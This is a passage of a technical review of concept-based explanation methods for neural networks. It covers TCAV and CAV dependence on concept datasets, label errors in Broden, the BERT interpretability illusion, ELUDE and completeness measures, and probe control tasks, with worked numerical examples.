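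The comparison of CAVs is more informative because it uses the same concept labels for both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that were common enough in both datasets and trained one CAV for each concept on each dataset. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it) of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the two CAVs for a concept pointed in very different directions. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The paper gives 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a figure, but 0.087 is probably correct because it matches the average of the 32 values in the supplement.

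The cosine similarity of two random directions in a space of 512 activations has a standard deviation of about 0.044. Of the 32 pairs, 18 have similarities within two standard deviations of zero. "Sofa" is one of them, with a similarity of −0.009, although its classifiers had AUCs of 96% and 91%. The most similar pair, for "ceiling", reached only 0.267.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the images in the two datasets differ. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, which may be why the explanation of corn fields includes "dog". Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

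### How one model can get two explanations

Suppose a model classifies a photograph as "bedroom" exactly when it contains a bed, but the only labelled concept is "lamp". Two concept datasets each contain 40 photographs with beds and 60 without. In set A, lamps appear in 32 of the 40 photographs with beds and 12 of the 60 without. In set B, they appear in 20 of the 40 and 30 of the 60.

| | Photographs with a lamp | Predicted "bedroom" | Photographs without a lamp | Predicted "bedroom" |
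|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 44 | 32 (73%) | 56 | 8 (14%) |
| Set B | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

Without a penalty, logistic regression gives "lamp" a weight equal to the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares the odds of the prediction "bedroom" with a lamp to the odds without one:

Set A: ln[(32 ÷ 12) ÷ (8 ÷ 48)] = ln 16 ≈ 2.8

Set B: ln[(20 ÷ 30) ÷ (20 ÷ 30)] = ln 1 = 0

The explanation can change with the labelled dataset even when the model stays the same. For a model that ignores lamps entirely, the explanation based on set A presents lamps as decisive, while the one based on set B presents them as irrelevant.

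Both calculations correctly describe how the predictions relate to lamps in their own sets. The weight of 2.8 is therefore not a fact about the model alone. High fidelity on set A does not rule out this dependence on the dataset, because the rule "bedroom if there is a lamp" agrees with the model on 80 of the 100 photographs in set A, but on only 50 of the 100 in set B.

If both datasets also had labels for "bed", the fitted rule would put its weight on "bed" in both and would no longer include "lamp". The explanation changes because the model uses a concept that has no label, and that concept's relation to a labelled concept differs between the datasets.

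### The examples behind a CAV

A CAV also depends on its negative examples, such as the random pictures that Kim and colleagues compared with striped ones. Any difference between the positive and negative sets can affect the CAV, even if it is not part of the concept.

The simplest way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. Suppose that in the two-activation layer from the zebra example, the first activation responds to grassland and the second to stripes. Suppose too that the striped pictures average (3, 4) and many of them show animals on grass.

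If the negatives are indoor photographs averaging (0, 0), the difference between the two averages is (3, 4). Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8), the CAV used earlier. If the negatives are grassland photographs averaging (3, 0), the difference is (0, 4), and the CAV is (0, 1). The striped pictures are the same in both cases, but grass contributes only to the first CAV.

With the new CAV, the sensitivity of each zebra photograph is simply the second entry of its gradient.

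| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with CAV (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The TCAV score falls from 3/5 to 2/5 because the sign for photograph 4 changes from positive to negative. Stripes seemed to raise the "zebra" score in most of the photographs, and now they seem to lower it in most of them.

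The best negatives depend on what the test is for. For CAVs that represent a confounder, an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany a class, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) concludes that all the examples should usually come from the same class. If a watermark appears mostly on zebra photographs, one would compare zebras with and without the watermark. With negatives from other classes, the CAV would mix the watermark with stripes and everything else that distinguishes zebras.

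Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much a probe can learn from such companions of a concept. They used 148 object concepts from Broden and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For "horse", the steps were:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other pictures without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
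3. Train a second probe with these 50 mistakes as its "positive" examples.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, with and without horses.

The second probe was trained without any pictures labelled "horse". Across all concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together, had a similarity of 0.44.

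Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not show that a CAV represents its concept. The accuracy of the second probe supports this, but the similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret. The first probe selected the false positives, so a second probe trained to recognise them will partly reproduce the first. Some of the false positives may also contain the object but lack its label. The visualisations give more direct evidence, because images generated to match the CAV for "car" contained vegetation and stretches of road.

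Someone can also alter the concept examples deliberately to make the explanation misleading. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that altered examples can change a TCAV result while the model stays fixed.

### Stability within one dataset

TCAV scores vary with the random draw even when the images come from a single source. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and they recommend averaging several runs of modest size.

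Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question this advice because dividing a fixed set of images among several CAVs leaves fewer for each and makes each one noisier. They instead use all the images for one CAV and change how the score is calculated. TCAV counts each photograph as 1 or 0 according to the sign of its sensitivity S. α-TCAV counts it as Φ(αS), where Φ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at S = 0, and α sets how steep the curve is. A photograph with sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half, and a small change in the CAV can no longer move it from 0 to 1.

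The zebra photographs show the effect. The table sets α to 1 and includes the CAV (0.8, 0.6), which represented a different random draw in the earlier discussion of TCAV.

| CAV | What changed | TCAV score | α-TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | Starting point | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Another random draw | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| (0, 1) | Grassland photographs as negatives | 0.40 | 0.43 |

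The smooth score hardly changes between random draws. It changes more with the second negative set, as it should, because that set alters what the score measures.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that, if the sensitivities are normally distributed, a suitable α gives the same average score as averaging several runs, with no larger variance. This makes the result easier to reproduce with images from the same source, but it cannot make the results from ADE20k and Pascal match.

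*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) includes the control missing from the experiment on ADE20k and Pascal. It splits the images for one model behaviour in two, explains each half with sets of concepts, and measures the overlap between the most frequent explanations. One combination of algorithms gave consistently high overlap. Longer explanations scored lower, partly because two sets that differ by a single concept count as different. Short explanations, at least, can therefore be stable when both halves come from the same source.

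Another kind of test changes the images being explained. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) disturbed regions of retinal photographs and measured how scores for concepts such as blood vessels and lesions changed. It compared concepts from a medical segmentation model with those from a vision-language model. The segmentation model located concepts more accurately, but the vision-language model was more stable under some kinds of image damage. A method that does well on one test of reliability may therefore do poorly on another.

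### Wrong labels

The examples so far have assumed that the labels are correct. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) checked a repackaged version of Broden, in which cropped images represent 170 concepts, because they had been getting inconsistent results. They used a vision-language model to find concepts whose positive and negative images were hard to tell apart. They expected to find concepts that the model did not understand, but when they looked at the images, they found wrong labels.

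They discarded 27 of the 170 concepts, or 16%, including "clock", "eye", "mouth", "faucet" and "bumper". A CAV trained on these concepts' faulty images may have little to do with its label, and repeated runs would not reveal this if they all used the same images.

The share of the original Broden that is wrong could be lower or higher than 16%. Many of the discarded concepts are small parts of objects, so the cropping may have caused some of the errors. Tokas and colleagues also inspected only the concepts with the worst results, and the other 143 may contain errors too. The repackaged version comes with the code of a widely used explanation method, so its errors can affect other studies.

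### The same effect in a language model

A similar problem can arise without any concept labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that represents a sentence by 768 activations. They took single units, called neurons in this literature, and read the sentences that activated each one most strongly.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each of three text collections. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear and apparently well-supported explanation.

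Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. They did not know whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction, or randomly chosen sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

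Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT giving similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, and to each collection of sentences occupying its own region of activation space. The top sentences for any direction come from the part of the collection furthest in that direction. Because sentences close together in activation space have similar meanings, the top sentences will appear to share a topic. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that were not there.

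However, the directions do have some meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word. Most of these trends did not carry over between collections, but some did. About 6% of the pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering collection, compared with about 3% expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

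*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently, and draws its text from a mixture of many collections. This defence is reasonable for such neurons, but the paper does not test it by repeating the experiment. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active only in one type of text.

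### Can the differences be explained away?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether units get different names from different datasets because they respond to several concepts. If unit 257 responds to both tents and buses, for example, both names would be correct, and each dataset would reveal one of them. For the 69 units in the supplement, they computed the IoU of both names on both datasets. Only 7 units had two names above 0.04 on the same dataset, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

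Their test probably misses some cases. Nine of the 69 units have the label "bus" under Pascal, and for all nine the IoU of "bus" on ADE20k is 0.0. The ADE20k label for a bus is "autobus", so the zeros are probably due to the different wording. Rare concepts have a similar problem. A unit marks 0.5% of all positions, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, however strongly the unit responds to it.

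The reply may therefore account for more than 7 units. Two of the nine "bus" units are "car" units according to ADE20k, which would make sense if they respond to vehicles in general. But the explanation can still mislead a user. If a unit responds to both tents and buses, a user with only ADE20k will see "tent" and have no sign that the name is incomplete.

Another reply is that different CAVs may serve equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used several kinds of probe to compute TCAV scores for the concept "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores from different probes were strongly correlated and seemed to differ mostly by a small constant. For the dog breeds, moving in the "dog" direction raised the class score about 70% of the time with every kind of probe. This is good evidence that the choice of probe matters little, but all the probes learned from the same source of labelled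 images. The choice of layer mattered more, and several late layers showed no clear effect for dogs.

Two CAVs can detect a concept equally well even if a class score rises along one and falls along the other. Suppose two activations are both high whenever a sofa is present and low otherwise. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then detect sofas equally well, although they are at right angles. If the "living room" score has weights of 2 and −1 on these activations, it rises in the first direction and falls in the second. The ADE20k and Pascal CAVs could therefore both detect concepts well despite their low similarity, but that low similarity is no reason to expect similar TCAV scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the CAVs, so how much the scores would have differed is unknown.

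The most practical response is to use a concept dataset that resembles the training data, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. They suggest measuring the resemblance by keeping the network's features and replacing its output layer with one trained on the concept dataset to imitate the original predictions. In their tests, the new layer reproduced 63.7% of the predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier and the CUB test images, which closely resemble its training images. These percentages also depend on the size of each dataset and the number of classes, so they measure similarity only roughly.

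A matched dataset would remove differences caused by unusual images, such as Pascal's sleeping dogs. Ramaswamy and colleagues admit that finding one is "easier said than done", because few large datasets have concept labels. They also tested each method in only one setting, so the effect could be smaller for other models and datasets.

Matching does not solve the problem in the bed-and-lamp example. If the training data resembled set A, a matched dataset would give "lamp" a weight of about 2.8 every time, although the model ignores lamps. The rule would predict the model's answers fairly well on similar photographs but fail on photographs of a furniture shop. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, which would expose this error if the relation between beds and lamps varied among them. By that test, "bed" is the best-supported concept in the two explanations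 of "bedroom", because it is the only leading concept they share.

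## How much of a model's behaviour can the available labels account for?

The ADE20k and Pascal explanations of "bedroom" both include "bed", but neither shows how much of the classifier's behaviour the listed concepts account for. Researchers measure this either by fidelity or by completeness, which is how well a network classifies when its later layers receive only concept scores.

### Completeness

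A set of ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain the predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore test concepts as a set:

1. Take the activations for each part of the input, such as a patch of a photograph, and multiply them by each concept's direction, as in the TCAV calculation. Set small products to zero and rescale the rest. The results are the concept scores, v(x).
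2. Train a small network, g, to turn the concept scores back into activations.
3. Pass these activations through the original network's remaining layers, h, without changing their weights, and record the predicted class.

completeness η = (accuracy of h(g(v(x))) with the best possible g − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the original network − chance)

"Chance" is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting it gives useless concepts a score of 0, while concepts that preserve all of the network's accuracy score 1. If a network is right on 90% of inputs from two equally common classes, and the version that sees only concept scores is right on 80%, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. In practice, g is a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, so the result is an estimate of the score the best possible g would give.

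Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, not of the individual concepts in it. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of m concepts are present and "no" otherwise, and each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1, but any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0, because the missing concept reverses the output half the time.

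The formula measures both accuracies against the true classes, not against the network's predictions. If the network is wrong on 10 photographs out of 100 and the version with concept scores is wrong on 10 others, completeness is 1, even though the two disagree on 20 photographs. Completeness also doesn't measure whether the concepts mean anything to a person. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, principal component analysis finds the directions that maximise a version of the score. These are the directions along which activations vary most, and they often don't correspond to anything a person could name.

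To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. They call the result ConceptSHAP. The share of concept i out of m concepts is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! ÷ m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The second bracket is the completeness that concept i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the concepts in S come before i. ConceptSHAP is therefore the average gain from adding a concept, over every order in which one could add them.

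Suppose "bed" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "lamp" alone 0.4, and the pair 0.7. "Bed" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. "Lamp" adds 0.4 if first and 0.1 if second, so its share is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.7, and the two concepts split the overlap equally.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and a weighted sum of two completeness scores leads to the same weighted sum of shares. The last condition lets Yeh and colleagues calculate shares for a single class that are consistent with the overall ones. Calculating the shares exactly requires a completeness score for every set of concepts. An experiment on animal photographs had 53 concepts, which form about 9 quadrillion sets, so they estimate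 the shares by regression.

In a classifier of film reviews, four automatically found concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted mostly of negative phrases and had ConceptSHAP shares of 0.280 and 0.306. The other two consisted mostly of positive phrases and had shares of 0.174 and 0.141. The shares add up to 0.90 rather than 0.97, presumably because they are estimates. Adding five phrases from the first negative concept to every review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364, although the second had the larger share. A concept's share therefore measures how much it helps to recover the predictions, which can differ from how strongly it changes them.

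### ELUDE: labels first, then the remainder

The concept scores in this calculation come from the network's activations, so a score named "bed" may also reflect things other than beds. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues use the human labels instead. For a photograph x, A(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes are present, f(x) is the list of 512 activations in the last hidden layer, and ŷ is the network's predicted class. The method fits two linear functions, one after the other.

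Step 1: choose the weights W to minimise

Σ cross-entropy(ŷ, W·A(x)) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

Step 2: keep W fixed and choose U and V to minimise

Σ cross-entropy(ŷ, W·A(x) + V·U·f(x))

The cross-entropy penalty grows as the rule gives a lower probability to the class the network chose. The λ term pushes many weights to exactly zero. In step 2, U reduces the 512 activations to r numbers, and V turns those into one extra score per class. If both steps ran at once, the second term could end up reproducing the network's output layer, with the labels unused. Without a limit on r, the second term would be as hard to understand as the original layer.

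To choose r, Ramaswamy and colleagues find the smallest number of dimensions with which the activations alone can imitate the model. They subtract the number of attributes with non-zero weights and pick a power of two close to the result. For a version of the scene classifier with 16 categories, the subtraction gave 32 − 29 = 3, but they chose 8, suggesting that the 29 attributes did not cover all the categories.

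The rule is rough at best, because one attribute doesn't necessarily replace one dimension. The figure of 32 is also strange, because a linear function with 16 outputs never needs more than 16 dimensions, however many activations it starts from. The need for 32 probably comes from the training procedure. The reduction to 8 dimensions is therefore less drastic than it seems, since 8 should be compared with 16 rather than 512.

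### What the labels reproduce

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to three versions of the ResNet18 scene classifier, with ADE20k as the concept dataset. They fitted the rules on 11,839 images and measured fidelity on 3,947 others.

Six of the 112 attributes reproduced 95.7% of the predictions of whether a scene was indoor or outdoor. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) count towards "outdoor", while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) count towards "indoor". For the 16 scene categories, such as "home/hotel" and "workplace", 29 attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the predictions. Adding four unlabelled dimensions raised this to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%.

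Ramaswamy and colleagues used a larger vocabulary of 660 attributes for all 365 scenes. On ADE20k, the network predicted 121 of the scenes more than 25 times each. The rule over attributes never predicted 46 of those 121, including "berth" and "arcade", and recovered more than 80% of the network's predictions for only eight: home office, bedroom, kitchen, dining room, bathroom, highway, street and skyscraper. Fidelity was just over 65% with 32 unlabelled dimensions and just over 70% with 64.

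These percentages should be compared with a ceiling below 100%, because even the activations do not allow a perfect imitation of the model. To find that ceiling, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the output layer on the ADE20k images, as they did when testing how closely a concept dataset resembles the training data. The new layer reproduced 97.7% of the model's indoor and outdoor predictions and 78.0% of its predictions for 16 categories.

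The original output layer is a linear function of the same activations, so a perfect solution exists, but training the new layer failed to find it. The missing 22 points show how much is lost by learning the function from about 12,000 images from a different collection, with only the predicted class as the target. The paper takes the 78.0% as a sign of how complex the classifier is, but a larger or better matched concept dataset would raise that ceiling without making the network any easier to understand.

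### A test of the 46.2%

The average for the 16 categories hides very uneven results.

| Category predicted by the network | Share that the attributes reproduce |
|---|---|
| Home/hotel | 99.0% |
| Commercial buildings/towns | 93.5% |
| Water/ice/snow | 60.6% |
| Forest/field/jungle | 40.2% |
| Workplace | 14.2% |
| Shopping/dining | 12.4% |
| Cultural/historical | 6.5% |
| Cabins/gardens/farms | 4.7% |
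| Outdoor transport | 3.2% |
| Seven others, including indoor sports, mountains and industrial sites | 0.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues mention that ADE20k is unbalanced, with more images of homes and hotels. A rule that ignored the photographs and always answered "home/hotel" would therefore also get a fairly good score. Its score would equal the share of test images that the network puts in this category, which is at most 47%, because the attribute rule gets 99% of these images right but only 46.2% of all images.

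The share of "home/hotel" is probably lower. *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context* (2020) counts 2,241 images of "street" among the 22,210 in ADE20k, or about 10%. If the network puts most of these under commercial buildings and towns, where the rule also does well, the share of "home/hotel" can be at most about 37%. *Halluci-Net* (2020) gives a lower limit, counting 1,528 bedrooms, or about 7% of ADE20k, without kitchens or living rooms. The rates in the table give a tighter lower limit for the most common category, since they can average 46.2% only if some category covers at least 14% of the images. If that category is "home/hotel", the constant answer would score between 14% and 37%, and the 29 attributes improve on it by 9 to 32 points.

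Counting every category equally removes the effect of the imbalance. The attribute rule then averages 21%, and a constant answer averages 6%. So the attributes carry information about the network's decisions, but most of the 46.2% comes from a few common categories. The result for indoor and outdoor scenes is much more convincing, because the rule comes within 2 points of its ceiling.

The zeros may come from the λ penalty rather than from missing words in the vocabulary. The penalty favours weights that help with many images, so rare categories end up with few attributes. "Indoor sports/leisure" has only one, sky, with a negative weight. This separates indoor from outdoor scenes but cannot distinguish a gymnasium from a hotel room. With more images of sport or a weaker penalty, the same labels might account for more of the model's behaviour.

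The form of the rule also limits how much the labels can account for. A weighted sum cannot express a decision such as "a bed or a desk, but not both", even though the two labels fully determine it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows this effect in networks that predict labelled concepts but also have an unlabelled side path to the output. One task was to add two handwritten digits, for which the digit labels were sufficient. Networks with a linear output layer were accurate only when they depended entirely on the side path, and were very inaccurate when they did not depend on it. A large residual can therefore mean that the rule is too simple, even when the labels are sufficient.

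Even the concepts listed in an explanation depend on which of the model's outputs it has to match. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, explained the same ResNet18 with ADE20k labels, matching either the network's scores for every class or only the predicted class. The top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (with a negative weight) and pillow in one case, and cap, buffet and saucepan in the other. They also encoded the concepts in three ways, as human labels, predicted probabilities or unrestricted scores. Across the six combinations of output and encoding, two explanations of a scene typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts.

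Part of this instability arises because the method had to choose one list of 32 concepts for all classes together, and because Ramaswamy and colleagues had first removed concepts that were strongly correlated with others. Still, the model and the concept dataset did not change. The *UFO* experiments also show why human labels reproduce less of the network's behaviour than predicted scores do. For the 16 categories, the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's was 2.95 with yes-or-no labels and 1.26 with unrestricted scores. The scores may contain information about things that nobody labelled, so some of the better match may not come from the named concepts.

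### Agreement without use

ELUDE fits the attributes first, so they get the credit for everything they share with the unlabelled activations. For the 16 categories, the attributes alone reproduce 46.2% of the predictions and the activations alone reproduce 78.0%. Labels should add little once all the activations are available. If both together also reproduce 78.0%, fitting the attributes first credits them with 46.2 percentage points and the activations with the other 31.8, whereas fitting the activations first credits them with all 78.0 and the attributes with none.

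| Order of fitting | Credit to the attributes | Credit to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes first, as in ELUDE | 46.2 | 31.8 |
| Activations first | 0 | 78.0 |
| Average of the two orders, as in ConceptSHAP | 23.1 | 54.9 |

None of the rows is the correct one. Fitting the attributes first is a reasonable way to measure how much the labels alone can account for, but it does not show that the network computes 46.2% of its decisions from those attributes.

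*ICON decomposition* (2026) also works in sequence. It divides the variance of a network's activations among labelled concepts using Type I sums of squares, which assign each concept only the variance that earlier concepts left unexplained. It then reports the share that no concept accounts for, assuming all the relations are linear. Changing the order of the concepts can shift variance from one to another, but it doesn't change their total or the residual. In ELUDE, the order also determines the size of the residual, because the activations are one of the two things being ordered.

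High fidelity has the same weakness, as the rule about lamps showed, since the model it described ignored lamps. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. If a model uses a feature that it should not use, and that feature can be reconstructed from others, an explanation can reproduce every decision without mentioning it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns of the opposite error, in which the explanation relies on race and the model does not. Correlation causes both errors, and photographs of rooms contain many correlated objects.

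Agreement may also be concentrated on the easy part of the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Similarly, a scene classifier and a rule about beds will agree on typical bedrooms, which almost any method would recognise. The photographs on which they differ are more informative about what the network has learned.

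### Looking inside the residual

Since the residual in ELUDE has only a few dimensions, Ramaswamy and colleagues could examine it directly. They first compared its heatmaps with those for the whole network. The residual responded less to objects in the middle of the picture and more to the edges. For 21 of the 29 attributes, its heatmap overlapped less with the labelled outlines than the network's did, and the average overlap fell from 8.8% to 6.5%. Most of the exceptions were background items such as wall, sky and floor. One would expect this pattern if the labels had already accounted for the main objects.

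Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values on each dimension. With only one or two dimensions, they saw no common theme. With four, castle-like buildings appeared at one end of one dimension and people eating at one end of another. With eight, the themes included shop windows and golf courses, and the paper also mentions bowling alleys. For some categories, the photographs only showed a subtype, such as galleries within "indoor cultural". They suggest labelling such themes and adding them to the vocabulary, which should leave fewer dimensions to explain.

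These names are suggestions about what the network uses, and the evidence for them is thin. Rotating the axes of the residual space and adjusting V to compensate leaves the predictions exactly the same. The fit therefore determines the space but not its individual dimensions, and a different rotation would bring other photographs to the top. The top photographs may seem to share a theme even when the dimension is arbitrary, as the top sentences for random directions in BERT do. A direct test would be to label castles, repeat step 1 and check whether fidelity rises, which Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report doing.

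There is better evidence that the space as a whole is useful. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-scene classifier into 16 classifiers, one per category, and dropped two that nearly always gave the same answer. They then explained the other 14 using the residual space from the 16-category model. This space did worse than one fitted for each classifier but much better than a random one. However, a random space is easy to beat, because directions along which the activations vary strongly would probably help with many tasks, whether or not they relate to missing concepts.

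Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against calling a model or its attributes sufficiently interpretable just because the residual has few dimensions. The number of dimensions is a poor measure of their importance. In the 16-category model, 8 dimensions raised fidelity by about 29 points, more than half of what the 29 attributes achieved. A single dimension could carry a watermark or another feature that decides the class.

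Interpretable Basis Decomposition also keeps a residual, but as a full list of weights for each class. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that this method and ELUDE tend to pick the same important attributes for the 365 scenes. In their six examples, however, the two methods' lists of six attributes share only 8 of 36 entries, with three for "movie theatre" and none for "embassy". Part of the difference is because ELUDE allows negative weights.

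### What a mathematical guarantee covers

All the figures so far come from experiments on particular datasets. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove limits on how incomplete a set of concepts can be. Their framework pairs an encoder, which turns activations into concept scores, with a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the scores. The main result is

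completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the difference between the network's original outputs and its outputs when the later layers receive the rebuilt activations. The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve. All three are root-mean-square errors over the same distribution of inputs. L is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify a change in the activations, and the second inequality assumes that L is finite.

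This holds because decoding the scores and applying the later layers is one possible function of the scores, so the best function does at least as well. If the later layers magnify any change by a factor of at most L, then with L = 3, an error of 2 in the activations leads to an error of at most 6 in the outputs.

Kůr and colleagues measure error against the network's own outputs, whereas Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true classes. The completeness error in Kůr and colleagues' work allows any function of the concept scores, so it is less demanding than it sounds. If every photograph in a finite dataset has slightly different scores, a lookup table can reproduce all the outputs, and the error is zero even for a single meaningless concept. The fidelity error is more useful because it is defined for a specific decoder.

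A second guarantee is that individual concepts' contributions to a class score add up exactly to the score computed from the rebuilt activations, if the decoder and the later layers together amount to a weighted sum plus a constant. Their total then differs from the network's real score only by the fidelity error. This holds for the last layer's class scores with a linear decoder, but generally not after the network converts the scores to probabilities. For other cases, the paper gives a limit that depends on how strongly the function curves.

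Kůr and colleagues tested the limits on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with 5, 25 or 50 automatically found concepts. The limits always held, but some were very loose. The actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit when the concepts came from just before the output layer, and about a tenth when they came from the last convolutional block. With a curved decoder, the limit for contributions was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

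A poor explanation can also have a valid guarantee. With linear decoders, the score of the predicted class was typically off by about 6. An error of that size in that score alone would change the odds in favour of the class by a factor of about 400. Even a small average error in the scores can change the prediction when two classes are nearly tied.

The guarantees do not establish that the concepts are meaningful. Treating each of the 512 activations as a "concept" makes the reconstruction perfect and every error zero, but explains nothing about the network. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts must be evaluated separately. They also point out that the guarantees do not apply directly to methods such as TCAV, which fit probes to human-chosen concepts, because these methods have no decoder. Adding a decoder to a set of labelled probes and measuring its reconstruction error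 would extend the inequality to labelled concepts, though with a small vocabulary the limit might be too loose to be useful.

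## Does the model use the concepts that can be read from its activations?

A rule about lamps can agree with a network that ignores lamps, so agreement does not establish that the network uses the concept. A successful probe does not establish it either. Three facts about a concept need separate evidence:

- The concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations.
- It is correlated with a class if the network assigns that class more often to inputs that contain the concept.
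- The network uses it if changing the concept, and nothing else, changes the output.

Suppose a layer has three activations, one each for beds, lamps and clocks. Each equals 1 if the photograph contains that object and 0 otherwise. The "bedroom" score is twice the bed activation. Lamps are more common in photographs with beds than in those without, while clocks are equally common in both.

| Concept | Decodable | Correlated with "bedroom" | Used for "bedroom" |
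|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clock | Yes | No | No |

A network can also use a concept that is not correlated with the class, if the concept raises the score in some photographs and lowers it equally in others. Researchers worked out most of these distinctions on language models, where probes had become a popular way to study what grammatical information a network encodes.

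### Can the probe learn random labels as well?

A probe can predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo with about 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of this reflects the activations and how much the probe learned by itself. If the activations identify the word, a flexible probe with enough examples could simply memorise which words are nouns. To measure this, they compared each probe with a control task:

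1. Assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 parts of speech at random, and keep that label wherever the word occurs.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these random labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
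| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

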